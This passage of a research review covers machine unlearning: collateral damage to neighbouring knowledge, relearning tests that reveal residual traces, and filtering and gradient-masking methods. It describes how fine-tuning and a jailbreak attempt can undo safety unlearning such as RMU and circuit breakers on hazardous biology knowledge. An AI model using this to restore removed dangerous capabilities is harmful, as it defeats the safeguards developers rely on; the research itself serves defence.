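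Su and colleagues predicted damage for forget sets on a subject left out of the predictors' training. The best rank correlations with the actual damage, where 1 is a perfect ordering, were 0.93 for gradient ascent, 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL and at least 0.51 for NPO. These figures are hard to reconcile with a further test on Llama, described as using the same procedure, in which the full predictor reached only 0.54 for gradient ascent, 0.59 for UNDIAL and 0.56 for NPO. In that test, distance alone gave 0.43, 0.60 and 0.35. The predicted ordering seems good enough to show which forget sets deserve a closer look, but Su and colleagues do not offer it as a substitute for testing the unlearned model, and they did not try it on methods like RMU that work on internal representations.

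*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that unlearning most affected the retained examples closest to the forget set in the target model's representations. The method it proposes therefore trains on those examples more often.

### Damage between entities that share directions

Some overlaps are hard to see in the text. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied entities such as countries, companies and medical concepts whose names produce very similar activations in at least one layer of a model. They asked models what each entity was, what category it belonged to and what it was associated with, and another language model scored each answer 0, ½ or 1. They then unlearned some entities and measured the change for others they had not targeted. The table gives averages over two models, three collections of entities and two unlearning methods.

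| Entities removed | Average drop for the entities under test | Average drop for unrelated entities |
|---|---|---|
| Ones that share directions with those under test | 0.331 | 0.082 |
| The same number, chosen at random | 0.052 | 0.027 |

The models often gave fluent but wrong answers about the damaged entities. One described Australia as a science-fiction film and death as a video game. The names of overlapping entities were spelled very differently, with an average similarity of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were moderately similar in meaning, at 0.66, so a reviewer might suspect some of these links but would miss many.

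The comparison with random removals matched the number of entities removed but not how thoroughly the model forgot them, so stronger forgetting could explain some of the difference. The overlap also depended on context. For 30 pairs in one model, the similarity was almost perfect when the names appeared alone but only 0.26 when they appeared in questions, compared with 0.13 for unrelated pairs. These experiments show that comparing representations can reveal a risk of damage that isn't apparent from the wording, but they don't establish that shared directions account for all of the damage.

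When Li, Zhu and colleagues increased the number of unlearning passes from one to eight in one setting, scores fell by about 0.8 both for the entities being removed and for those meant to be left alone. Repairing the damage also undid some of the forgetting in Llama. When they retrained it to restore the damaged entities while suppressing the removed ones, the removed entities' scores still rose in all six settings, by 0.08 to 0.29. On Qwen the change was small, between −0.05 and 0.08. Rehearsal caused the same conflict between repair and forgetting in the yes-or-no network.

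### Varying the data

All these results are correlations. Related texts share words, facts and style as well as representations, and any of these could explain why a model's performance drops on them together. To test whether entanglement causes the damage, researchers have to vary entanglement while holding the other factors constant.

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, made an early attempt to measure collateral damage in image classifiers. They measured the entanglement of the forget and retain sets by dividing the spread of activations within each set by the separation between the sets. They chose forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high entanglement from the same training data. They then scored each unlearned model by how closely its accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets matched that of a model retrained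 without the forget set, with 1 being a perfect match.

On CIFAR-10, every method's score fell as entanglement rose. The table includes NegGrad+, a form of gradient difference, and the original model with no unlearning.

| Entanglement | Retrained model's accuracy on the forget set | Score with no unlearning | Score with NegGrad+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 0.944 | 0.941 |
| Medium | 94% | 0.928 | 0.920 |
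| High | 77% | 0.759 | 0.800 |

The choice of images changed how much the model had to forget. With low entanglement, the retrained model still recognised 95% of the forgotten images, so there was little to remove, and doing nothing scored as well as NegGrad+. With high entanglement, accuracy on the forget set had to fall from 100% to 77%.

The lower scores are also weak evidence of collateral damage. On the highly entangled set, NegGrad+ kept almost 100% accuracy on the retain set and lost points mainly because it forgot too little. Its accuracy on the forget set was 95%, compared with 77% for the retrained model. SalUn, which trains the model on wrong labels, also kept almost all its retained accuracy, but its accuracy on the forget set fell to 41%. Zhao and colleagues call a drop below the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set overforgetting. Their experiment shows that entangled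 forget sets are harder to unlearn correctly, and that unlearning them can either leave traces or forget too much.

### Varying the model

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed and varied the model. They trained six 254-million-parameter language models on English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens. The forget set was the biology articles, about 3.7% of the text. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment were treated as adjacent subjects, and the rest formed the retain set.

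They controlled entanglement with selective gradient masking, a training method that others developed for removing capabilities. It reserves a small part of the network for biology. In each of the 16 layers, this part consists of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units. Training then depends on the text:

| Training text | What changes | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| All biology articles | The program cancels the gradients of weights outside the biology part | Biology part only |
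| A random 10% of other text | The program switches the biology part off | All other weights |
| The remaining 90% of other text | Nothing | All weights |

Masking prevents biology articles from shaping the rest of the network and trains the rest to work without the biology part. Wybitul and colleagues trained the six models with masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps, and normally before that. They left the biology part in place afterwards because they wanted to vary only entanglement.

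Three measures tested whether masking had worked by comparing final-layer activations for 1,024 texts from each group of subjects. Each text's activations were averaged into one point, so each group formed a cloud of points. The first measure compares the spread within the clouds with the gap between them. The second, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the clouds' average positions after a nonlinear transformation. The third, a Wasserstein distance, reflects how far the points of one cloud would have to move to match the other. All three showed biology separating from the other subjects as masking increased, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%. The distance between retained and adjacent subjects also grew, but only a third to a quarter as much.

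They then applied three unlearning methods to every model: RMU, weighted gradient ascent and weight-distance regularisation. Weighted gradient ascent is a form of gradient difference that concentrates on the tokens the model predicts most confidently. Weight-distance regularisation trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their starting values. The table compares the most separated models with the one trained without masking, at the point where unlearning had raised the loss on biology by 0.4. This rise means that the probability the model gives to each correct token has fallen by about a third on average.

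| Method | Increase in loss on retained subjects | Increase in loss on adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times smaller | About 4 times smaller |
| Weight-distance regularisation | About 1.3 times smaller, within overlapping errors | Same order, within overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times smaller | No clear order |

Under RMU, the model with 20% masking was an exception, doing about as well as the most separated models although it was in the more entangled group on all three measures. The result for RMU on adjacent subjects may be unclear because RMU did so little damage that differences between models were hard to detect. On retained subjects, its damage was about a hundredth of that from weight-distance regularisation.

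This is the most direct evidence so far that entanglement causes collateral damage. Wybitul and colleagues made every model unlearn the same thing, whereas the study of image generators compared different concepts within a model. But they note that masking may alter other properties of a model besides entanglement. Masking also confines what the network learns from biology articles to a few weights, and that alone might make unlearning less harmful, however entangled the representations are. The team also trained only one model at each level of masking, so the exception at 20% could be an accident of that training run.

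In RippleBench, the pattern of damage was almost identical across four families of models and depended mainly on the unlearning method. Developers trained all those models in the ordinary way, on broadly similar text, so their entanglement may hardly have differed, and the finding may therefore be compatible with the result above. In both studies, the method mattered a great deal. Separating biology from the rest in the masking experiment reduced damage by a factor of four at most, much less than the difference between RMU and weight-distance regularisation.

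### How averages hide local damage

When other researchers scored the unlearning methods in RippleBench on MMLU, they reported only minimal loss. Rinberg and colleagues tested knowledge close to the target and found substantial damage there. If a model loses 30 points in one subject on a test of 50 equally weighted subjects, its average falls by only 0.6 points, which is easy to dismiss as noise. A gap can also have little effect on the score for a single subject if most of that subject's questions are about something else.

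Averages over a retain set can also understate damage, because the unlearning method trains on that set and so repairs damage there first. In the masking experiment, no method trained on the adjacent subjects, and these were damaged more than the retained ones. Su and colleagues cite a similar finding that standard benchmark scores stayed high after unlearning had corrupted a good deal of other knowledge. Damage to entities that share directions is even harder to find, because testers don't know which entities to ask about, and a general benchmark is unlikely to include a question as basic as what Australia is.

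### Lost transfer or overshooting

A model retrained without biology articles will be worse at predicting medical ones, because it has missed the knowledge that biology would have contributed. If the retrained model is the standard, this lost transfer is legitimate, and only a further loss is overshooting. For any text x, the total increase in loss is the sum of the two:

L(unlearned) − L(original) = [L(retrained) − L(original)] + [L(unlearned) − L(retrained)]

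Suppose a model's loss on medical articles rises from 3.00 to 3.25 after unlearning biology, and a model trained without biology has a loss of 3.10 on the same articles. Then 0.10 of the increase is lost transfer and the other 0.15 is damage.

Rinberg and colleagues similarly distinguish unavoidable spillover from incidental spillover. Some is unavoidable, they argue, because a model can rebuild a capability from harmless fragments, so a clean removal would have to take the fragments too. Spillover is incidental when, for example, a method suppresses knowledge of two researchers together just because the training text often mentions both. But losing the fragments is unavoidable only if the goal is to make the model incapable, since a model retrained without the targeted documents would still have any fragments it could learn from other documents.

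Few studies can calculate how much of the damage is overshoot and how much is lost transfer, because nobody retrains a model with 8 billion parameters for each forget set. Sometimes the size of the forget set indicates which is larger. A model retrained without 50 Wikipedia passages would perform almost identically to the original on nine other subjects, so nearly all of the 2.42-fold increase in perplexity there must be overshoot. The same is true of the error when a model identifies Australia as a film after unlearning other entities. When the forget set is all of biology or virology, lost transfer could be a large part of the damage.

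Wybitul and colleagues trained a model without biology and stopped unlearning soon after the loss on biology passed that model's. They note that any further increase would reflect general degradation, not the removal of knowledge. This limits overshoot on the forget set. On adjacent subjects, however, they compared each model with its own state before unlearning, so the fourfold difference there includes both damage and the loss of transfer from biology.

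Masking may have reduced transfer. In the most separated models, biology articles trained only the small biology part, so those models may have gained less from biology when learning medicine and had less to lose when they forgot it. If so, part of their advantage comes from having missed some of that gain during training, which a comparison with each model's own starting point doesn't measure.

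## Relearning tests on modern models

An unlearned model that fails on the forget set may have lost the information or may only be unable to use it. To find out which, researchers train the model a little further and test it again. If its score on the forget set rises, the training may have brought a residual trace back into use. But the new data may instead have taught the model the answers, or the model may have worked them out from knowledge it was allowed to keep. It is also possible that unlearning left the model unable to answer questions of any kind, and the further training repaired that.

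Giving a retrained model the same training helps to separate these explanations. This model never saw the forget set, so its score afterwards shows how much new teaching, inference and an undamaged ability to answer can achieve together. Atkins and Murre made the same kind of comparison in small networks.

The relevant comparison is between the models' final scores, not their gains. Suppose the retrained model scores 50% before the extra training and 55% after it. An unlearned model that rises from 10% to 55% has gained nine times as much, but a repaired ability to answer could explain the whole gain. If it rises to 90% instead, only a trace can explain the 35 points above the retrained model's score, apart from random variation between training runs.

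### Recovery from the retain set alone

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, applied this control to image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain. They trained ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10 and then used ten methods to unlearn 500 of its 50,000 training images. In one version the 500 images were all airplanes, and in another they came from every class.

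The result depended on how typical the forgotten images were. A network can recognise a typical airplane without having trained on that picture, so the retrained model got essentially all of these right. This left nothing for unlearning to remove or for further training to restore. Randomly chosen airplanes gave nearly the same result, because most airplanes are typical. But on atypical airplanes, the retrained model was right slightly less than half the time.

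Several unlearning methods also brought accuracy on the atypical airplanes down to around 50%. Siddiqui and colleagues then briefly trained the networks on the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten images. Accuracy on the forgotten airplanes rose to nearly 100% for SCRUB (which trains a network to give different outputs from its original ones on the forget set), random relabelling, and circuit breakers (which change internal representations). The retrained model stayed just below 50%.

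This is strong evidence of a trace. The retrained model had trained on the same retain set from the start and then received the same extra training, so neither new teaching nor inference can explain the difference. The difference was even clearer when the forgotten images came from every class. The retrained model's accuracy on them stayed very low, while many of the unlearned networks again reached nearly 100%. Adding 100 of the forgotten images to the extra training did not improve the retrained model's accuracy on the others.

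Methods such as SCRUB push the network away from its old answers on the forget set while training it on the retain set. Perhaps this push only shifted the weights slightly, and they moved back when it stopped. Chang and Khanna argued that examples a network has memorised individually are easier to remove, and atypical images are probably memorised this way. If so, they are also easy to relearn.

The forgotten images came back somewhat less when Siddiqui and colleagues did the extra training with test images, which the network had never trained on, instead of the retain set. The difference shrank as they added more of the forgotten images to the training.

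### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that the vulnerable methods had not moved the network far enough. They measured the distance between the original weights θ and the unlearned weights θ′:

d = √(Σᵢ (θ′ᵢ − θᵢ)²)

SCRUB, circuit breakers and random relabelling moved the weights only a short distance. Two methods that train on the retain set while penalising large weights moved the weights further and resisted relearning better. Training on the retain set without the penalty did not unlearn the images at all.

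They also tested linear mode connectivity. Two networks with weights θ and θ′ are linearly connected if accuracy stays high for every network on the straight line between them, which has weights (1 − t)θ + tθ′ for t from 0 to 1. Accuracy collapsed partway along the line between the original network and the retrained one, although both had started from the same random weights. It did not collapse between the original network and the one unlearned with SCRUB.

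The team built three unlearning methods on these observations:

| Method | What it does | Resistance to relearning on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight distortion | Adds random noise to every weight, then trains on the retain set | High |
| Weight-distance regularisation | Trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values | High |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | Trains on the retain set while raising the loss halfway back to the original network | Lower |

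Connectivity-based fine-tuning created a larger barrier than the other methods but moved the weights relatively little. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore consider weight distance the more reliable predictor. The ranking of methods can change, though, since connectivity-based fine-tuning resisted relearning well on CIFAR-100. They contradict themselves about a network with twice as many weights, describing weight-distance regularisation both as having become susceptible and as highly robust. They had not tuned the settings for that network.

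The distance a network's weights move is a useful warning sign, but it does not measure how much the network has forgotten. If a unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, multiplying its incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten moves the network a long way without changing any of its answers. A short move can also be enough to forget something completely. In the Hopfield network with 50 random patterns, deleting one pattern exactly leaves no trace but changes the weights by only about 14% of their total length. That deletion moves the weights in exactly the right direction, which distance does not measure. Moving far may help mainly because nobody knows the right direction.

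The methods that best resisted relearning had the lowest test accuracy. Weight-distance regularisation also did far more damage than RMU in the masking experiment on language models.

### Why unrelated text can bring back an answer

Relearning first attracted attention in language models. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) recounts the findings from 2024. Shengyuan Hu's team made a model forget a passage from a Harry Potter novel, but the model reproduced it after being trained on general descriptions of the characters. Deeb and Roger found that training on other subjects, such as chemistry, could undo the unlearning of business exam questions. Łucki and colleagues also recovered forgotten knowledge using data largely unrelated to it.

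Siddiqui and colleagues think such results are hard to interpret because it is unclear what a language model should have forgotten and what it may still infer, and because scores depend on how a question is worded.

Yoon and colleagues avoided most of these problems by using invented people. They started from a version of Llama 2 7B trained on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. After making the model unlearn ten of these authors, they tested whether it would still give an author's full name when asked who was born in a certain place on a certain date. They then compared two kinds of further training. One used other questions about the ten authors, such as where they were born or what they wrote. The other used questions that asked for the full names of different authors, in almost the same words as the test.

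Under all three unlearning methods tested, training on questions about different authors brought back more of the forgotten names than training on other questions about the forgotten authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, other questions about the forgotten authors restored no names, while a few updates on similarly worded questions about different authors restored some. With SCRUB, the questions about different authors restored the names completely.

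A model trained without the ten authors scored 0% throughout both kinds of further training, even though the questions about the forgotten authors contain the names the test asks for. Learning that a named author was born in Kuwait City evidently did not enable the model to supply the name from the birthplace. Neither training set taught the answers, so the recovered names came from a trace.

To explain the effect, Yoon and colleagues divided each answer into its stock phrasing ("The full name of the author is") and the name itself. As gradient ascent continued, the loss rose faster on the stock phrasing than on the name, so the model had mainly learned not to begin the sentence. Any training that restored the sentence could then bring back the name. Similarly worded questions also produced activations and gradients much closer to those of the forgotten questions than other questions did.

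This resembles what happened in the linear network with ten related facts. Unlearning had shifted all the outputs together, and relearning one fact repaired much of the error on the rest.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that similar wording matters more than a shared topic. The comparison does not quite establish this, because the similarly worded questions are also about the same kind of fact. Asking for other authors' names in very different words would separate the effect of wording from that of the kind of fact. A further experiment gives their view some support, since rewording the questions before unlearning largely prevented recovery.

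They also reanalysed BLUR, an earlier benchmark in which text on the forgotten topic had restored the most. BLUR's training sets differed in size, so some models received more updates than others. With equal numbers of updates, most of the advantage disappeared. On Harry Potter trivia, even meaningless Latin filler restored about as much as text about Harry Potter. The filler contained nothing about Harry Potter, so the model could not have learned or inferred the answers from it. But the score measured how closely the answers matched the original model's wording, so a model that had only become fluent again would also have scored higher.

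### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls forgetting reversible if further training restores performance on the forget set, and catastrophic if knowledge the model was meant to keep also collapses. The ideal is forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

Their main experiments used Yi-6B, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and a forget set of research abstracts and computer code. A single, gentle round of unlearning modestly lowered accuracy on the forget set, and further training recovered most of the loss. They then sent the model 100 unlearning requests in a row. The table shows the results of gradient ascent with three sizes of update, before and after further training on the forget set. Each cell gives accuracy on the forget set, then on retained texts.

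| Size of unlearning updates | After unlearning | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 78.9% / 65.5% | – |
| Small | 16.8% / 14.4% | 80.8% / 65.2% |
| 1.7 times as large | 9.1% / 6.2% | 80.0% / 65.0% |
| 10 times as large | 0.0% / 0.0% | 2.1% / 1.8% |

With the largest updates, unlearning wrecked the model. The recovery after smaller updates is impressive, but there are good reasons to doubt that it shows a trace of the forgotten texts. Xu and colleagues did not compare it with a retrained model, and they trained the unlearned model on the forget set itself, which taught it the answers directly. That is probably why some scores ended above the original model's, though Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning had improved the model's representations. Even without this training, a model that had never seen these abstracts could probably predict them fairly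 well from its knowledge of others.

Training on the forget set also restored performance well outside it. In the middle row, accuracy on school mathematics problems had fallen from 39.6% to zero, and this training brought it back to 39.9%. The model had evidently kept its mathematical ability but could not use it. The training therefore reversed a general breakdown, and the return of the forgotten texts may have been part of that recovery.

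A comparison of different types of training data supports the same conclusion. In a similar run, accuracy on the forget set had dropped to zero. The table's columns show the amount of new data as a percentage of the forget set's size.

| Data for further training | 10% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 67.3% | 75.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| Retain set | 0.05% | 11.2% | 45.2% | 75.9% |
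| Unrelated texts | 0.02% | 6.5% | 38.8% | 65.7% |

Training on unrelated texts restored most of the model's accuracy on the forget set, although those texts cannot have taught it much about that material. The recovery must therefore come from a trace of the material left in the model, a restored ability to answer questions, or both. Only a comparison with a model retrained without the forget set could show how much of the 65.7% depends on a trace.

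Other ways of recovering the forgotten material failed. Xu and colleagues tried storing the weights at lower precision, rephrasing the prompt, adding a standard jailbreak (text meant to get around a model's safeguards) and including five examples from the forget set in the prompt. None raised accuracy above 0.03%. These methods change the weights slightly or not at all, and a model this damaged probably can't make sense of any prompt. We therefore can't infer much from these failures about what a better-preserved model would reveal.

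Further training also recovered accuracy in models treated with other unlearning methods. After RMU with medium-sized updates, it raised accuracy from 22.1% to 78.5% on the forget set and from 38.5% to 63.8% on retained texts.

Xu and colleagues report one case that came close to their ideal. They used a method that changes only the most influential weights, and did the further training without the forget set:

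| Further training on | Forget set, before and after | Retained texts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the retain set | 37.8% → 46.9% | 55.9% → 58.3% |
| Unrelated texts | 27.8% → 31.5% | 51.4% → 53.5% |

They cautiously call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible". In their main experiments, a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance, but here they used none of the forget set. Accuracy on retained texts had also fallen by 10 to 14 points, a large drop for forgetting that is supposed to cause no collateral damage. If a retrained model would score well above 31.5% on these texts, the unlearned model is still suppressing something.

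A test of whether texts were in the training data gave especially misleading results. It computes an AUROC from the probabilities the model gives to each text's least likely tokens. The AUROC was 0.71 for the original model and 0.26 for the wrecked one. An AUROC of 0.26 separates the forget set from the retained texts as well as 0.74 does, with the sign reversed, so the drop did not show successful forgetting. After further training the AUROC rose to 0.745, although the model could still do almost nothing.

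Xu and colleagues tried to predict which models would recover by measuring how far each layer's average activations had moved along the two directions in which the activations originally varied most. In Yi-6B, the average distance was about 10 for the two models that recovered and 133 for the one that did not. But the scale differs between models. Qwen3-14B recovered from a distance of 40, while an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 failed to recover from 34. As with distance between weights, a large value may show that a model is hard to restore, but it does not show that the model forgot the right things.

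### Entanglement and what leaks

In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025, revised 2026), Shah, Hu and Le asked whether a fact's connections to other facts predict whether it survives unlearning. They tested recall only with prompts, without further training, so their results cover what a model still outputs, not everything its weights contain.

They measure entanglement using text instead of the model's representations. For Harry Potter, they built a network of 1,296 characters, places and other entities, linking those that appear in the same chapter. They built another for US senators from Wikipedia articles. A prompt scores higher when it mentions more entities close to the most prominent ones. A mention of a prominent entity counts as 1, and each link further away multiplies this by 0.85.

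Before unlearning, models recalled entangled facts more often, with correlations between entanglement and recall of 0.39 to 0.51. After unlearning by training models to give generic continuations, the correlations were weaker but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. After unlearning by gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs, they were negative in all eight combinations of subject and model, at −0.14 to −0.25.

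Shah and colleagues attribute the reversal to catastrophic interference. An entangled fact shares weights with many others in the forget set, so gradient ascent on each of those facts damages it further. Damage to similar patterns in a Hopfield network adds up over a forget set in the same way. Under this explanation, entanglement makes a fact easier to recall from an intact network but also easier to damage by unlearning the facts that share its weights.

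To test for cause and effect, they reworded prompts to mention more or fewer connected entities while asking the same thing. Raising the score of low-scoring prompts increased recall from 0.11 to 0.69 after the generic training, but reduced it from 0.13 to 0.04 after gradient ascent. Lowering the score of high-scoring prompts had the opposite effects.

This shows that the wording of a prompt matters, but it's weaker evidence about how the model stores a fact. Naming a character instead of writing "he" raises the prompt's score, but it also gives the model a hint. It's also puzzling that, after gradient ascent and before any rewording, recall was 0.37 for high-scoring prompts and only 0.13 for low-scoring ones, although the overall correlation was supposed to be negative. Even if the correlation of −0.25 is correct, it accounts for only about 6% of the variation in recall. Entanglement seems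 to affect what leaks, but a developer who wants to use it as a warning needs to know which unlearning method it applies to.

### Forgotten classes that stay clustered

Class unlearning is meant to make an image classifier unable to recognise a whole category. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, Ha, Park and Yoon (2026) found that the layer before the output often still grouped images of the forgotten class together, even when the classifier never gave the right label. They could reconnect the group to its label using five images of the class. On CIFAR-10, this restored accuracy on the forgotten images to 84% for the unlearning method DELETE, 95% for SalUn and almost 100% for Boundary Expand.

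But it also brought a retrained model to 59%. A network that has learned to distinguish cats, horses and trucks has features that group frogs together too, even if it has never seen a frog. So a surviving cluster is not necessarily a trace, and much of the recovery was new learning. With ten classes forgotten on CIFAR-100, the retrained model reached 45% and DELETE only 32%. Plain gradient ascent ended at 2.5% on CIFAR-10, so far below the retrained model that it is evidence of overshooting, since a model that had never seen the class would learn it more easily.

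In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) removed most of the new teaching by adjusting the classifier's last layer with artificial activations instead of real images. They then tested the classifier on real images of the forgotten class. The table gives the accuracy on that class after the adjustment, averaged over ten classes forgotten one at a time.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
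|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 33% | 47% | 39% |
| SCRUB | 33% | 75% | 36% |
| SalUn | 81% | 36% | 23% |
| DELETE | 95% | 61% | 34% |
| Bad Teacher | 96% | 97% | 44% |

Even the retrained model recognised a third or more of the images from a class it had never seen. The artificial activations came from regions where the classifier was unsure, which is where images of an unfamiliar class tend to fall. Dehghani and colleagues therefore attribute only the excess over the retrained model to earlier training on the class. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, that excess is large for several methods and is good evidence of a trace. On TinyImageNet, only two of the ten methods ended above the retrained model on average. The study's headline scores make the effect look larger because they are each method's largest excess over the ten classes.

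An unlearning method that passes one relearning test can still have left a trace that another would find. On CIFAR-10, SCRUB was no easier to reverse than retraining when Dehghani and colleagues adjusted the last layer, but it was almost completely reversible when Siddiqui and colleagues trained the whole network. The forget sets also differed, with one study removing a complete class and the other removing individual unusual images.

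### Which small-network predictions hold

Hinton and Plaut found that relearning some associations restores others, and this also happens in networks thousands of times larger than theirs. The experiments on image classifiers and on invented authors both showed it, with a retrained model as a control. The results also support Hinton and Plaut's explanation, since recovery was greater when the new examples moved the weights in nearly the same direction as the forgotten ones would have, as happened with similarly worded questions.

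Stone and Jupp proved that, in a linear network whose weights have drifted at random, relearning old associations helps more than learning new ones. In the image classifiers, too, images from the original training restored more than new images did. The Yi-6B results are consistent with this but don't test it properly, because the retain set was also closer in subject to the forget set.

A shift shared by many outputs explains the large gains from unrelated text better than Harvey and Stone's geometry does. Gradient ascent had made the model worse at almost everything, and training on almost anything started to reverse that. The geometry predicts that improvement will be frequent but tiny and brief, while unrelated text took Yi-6B from zero to 65.7%.

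The linear theory predicts recovery after random drift, but the amount depends on how many associations the network relearns relative to its number of weights. Siddiqui and colleagues' networks had about 11 million weights and 49,500 retained images. Even if each image's ten outputs counted as separate associations, relearning them all would remove less than 5% of the error in a linear network of that size. The theory would therefore predict weak recovery after weight distortion, whether the noise destroyed the information about the forgotten images or only made it unrecoverable by training on the retained ones.

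## Ways to leave less behind, and what they cost

Most traces found in language models arise because the model learns the unwanted material in weights it shares with other capabilities, and unlearning changes those weights only slightly, so further training can reverse the change. A developer can try to prevent this at any stage, from choosing the training data to editing the finished model. If staying close to the old weights makes the material easier to recover, methods that start from new weights should resist relearning best, though they also tend to require the most compute.

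### Before training: filtering the data

Leaving the unwanted material out of the training data avoids having to remove what a model learned from it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to the WMDP biology questions. Their filter first runs a keyword search and keeps any document containing fewer than two terms from a list of suspect words. A small classifier then checks the rest. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much compute as training the model.

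The stronger of the two filters skips the classifier and removes every document the keywords flag, which is about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. When applied in the final phase, the classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents, so the stronger filter probably discards a lot of harmless text.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on another version of the test, in which they judged each answer separately. Filtering caused no measurable loss of general ability or of school and college biology. But the team left virology and medical genetics out of these checks because they overlap so much with the target, and in RippleBench unlearning did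 the most damage to the topics nearest the target.

To see whether the knowledge would come back, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the filtered subjects. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as existing safeguards added after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

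Apart from the filter's mistakes, a filtered model is equivalent to one retrained without the material. It had to learn the material for the first time from the 300 million tokens, so its slow progress is a good standard for judging unlearned models. The result also fits the prediction about distance, because the model's weights were never close to those of a model that knew the material. Its resistance to learning the material is modest in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of training can probably run thousands, and they expect good training data to be harder to obtain. The WMDP datasets and questions, for example, cost over $200,000 to make.

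Filtering cannot stop a model from using hazardous information in its prompt. When the prompt included the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at this, but every combination of safeguards failed when the models received both further training and an abstract in the prompt.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for removing tendencies, such as producing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful content. These models did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can acquire a tendency without any precise knowledge.

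### During training: deleting designated weights

If a filter misses a hazardous document, the whole network trains on it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) instead uses selective gradient masking to confine the unwanted subject to a small part of the network, then sets that part's weights to zero after training. This keeps unwanted and wanted knowledge from coming to share weights. Wybitul and colleagues used the same technique to vary entanglement.

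To test the method's tolerance of labelling errors, they trained a network with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. They left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled, so training on it could change any weight. After the deletion, the network predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary network whose training included 965,000 tokens of Spanish. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network. All of that text would have counted as leakage if a filter had missed it.

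The likely reason is that the labelled stories make one part of the network good at Spanish, and unlabelled Spanish then mostly changes that same part. Shilov and colleagues found that Spanish text produced much larger gradients, relative to the size of the weights, in the Spanish part than elsewhere. Leakage also fell as they increased the network from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but commercial models are far larger.

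They then removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They compared this with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss as each model, so a higher figure means worse performance.

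| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | Masking and deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography and history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on general subjects because they used the same compute on fewer topics. Masking made general training slightly less efficient, and it harmed medicine and related subjects far more than the weak filter did. Since the weak filter produces the retrained model, lost transfer from biology articles explains only a small part of that harm. Some of the rest may be the loss of biology that the model would have learned from medical articles. A developer who wants incapability would welcome that loss, but under influence removal it counts as damage.

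The relearning test measured how much training on an equal mix of biology and other text it took to bring the loss on biology back to its level in an ordinary model. The model unlearned with RMU needed 50 steps, the weak-filter model needed 325, and the strict-filter model and the masked model each needed 350. The RMU model's training included 13 million tokens of biology and the masked model's 92 million, equivalent to about a tenth and two thirds of the roughly 137 million tokens in the biology articles.

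The masked model was slightly less capable in general, which might have slowed its relearning. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at about the same general loss as the masked model. The masked model still took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model, but the masked model's biology loss fell faster at first. They infer that the deletion had removed some of the biology only superficially.

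This method is an exception to the rule that small changes to the weights are easy to reverse. The deleted part contains about 1.7% of the model's weights. If those weights are of typical size, setting them to zero changes the weight vector by only about 13% of its length, close to the figure for exact deletion in the Hopfield network. A small change was enough because training had kept most of the biology out of the other weights.

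The developer has to choose the subject before training begins. The version before deletion could in principle serve trusted users, such as medical researchers, but with the settings above it was nearly as bad at biology as the version after deletion. Looser masking gave a better compromise, with a compute figure for biology of 30% before deletion and 88% after.

### After training: moving away from the old weights

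Most developers want to change a model they have already trained. Lee and colleagues found that training such a model to match the outputs of a model never exposed to the capability did not stop it from relearning the capability quickly. When they trained a randomly initialised network to match the same outputs, it relearned about as slowly as the never-exposed model. The two matched models behaved almost identically before the relearning test but had started from different weights. This is unusually direct evidence that old weights preserve a trace that does not appear in the outputs.

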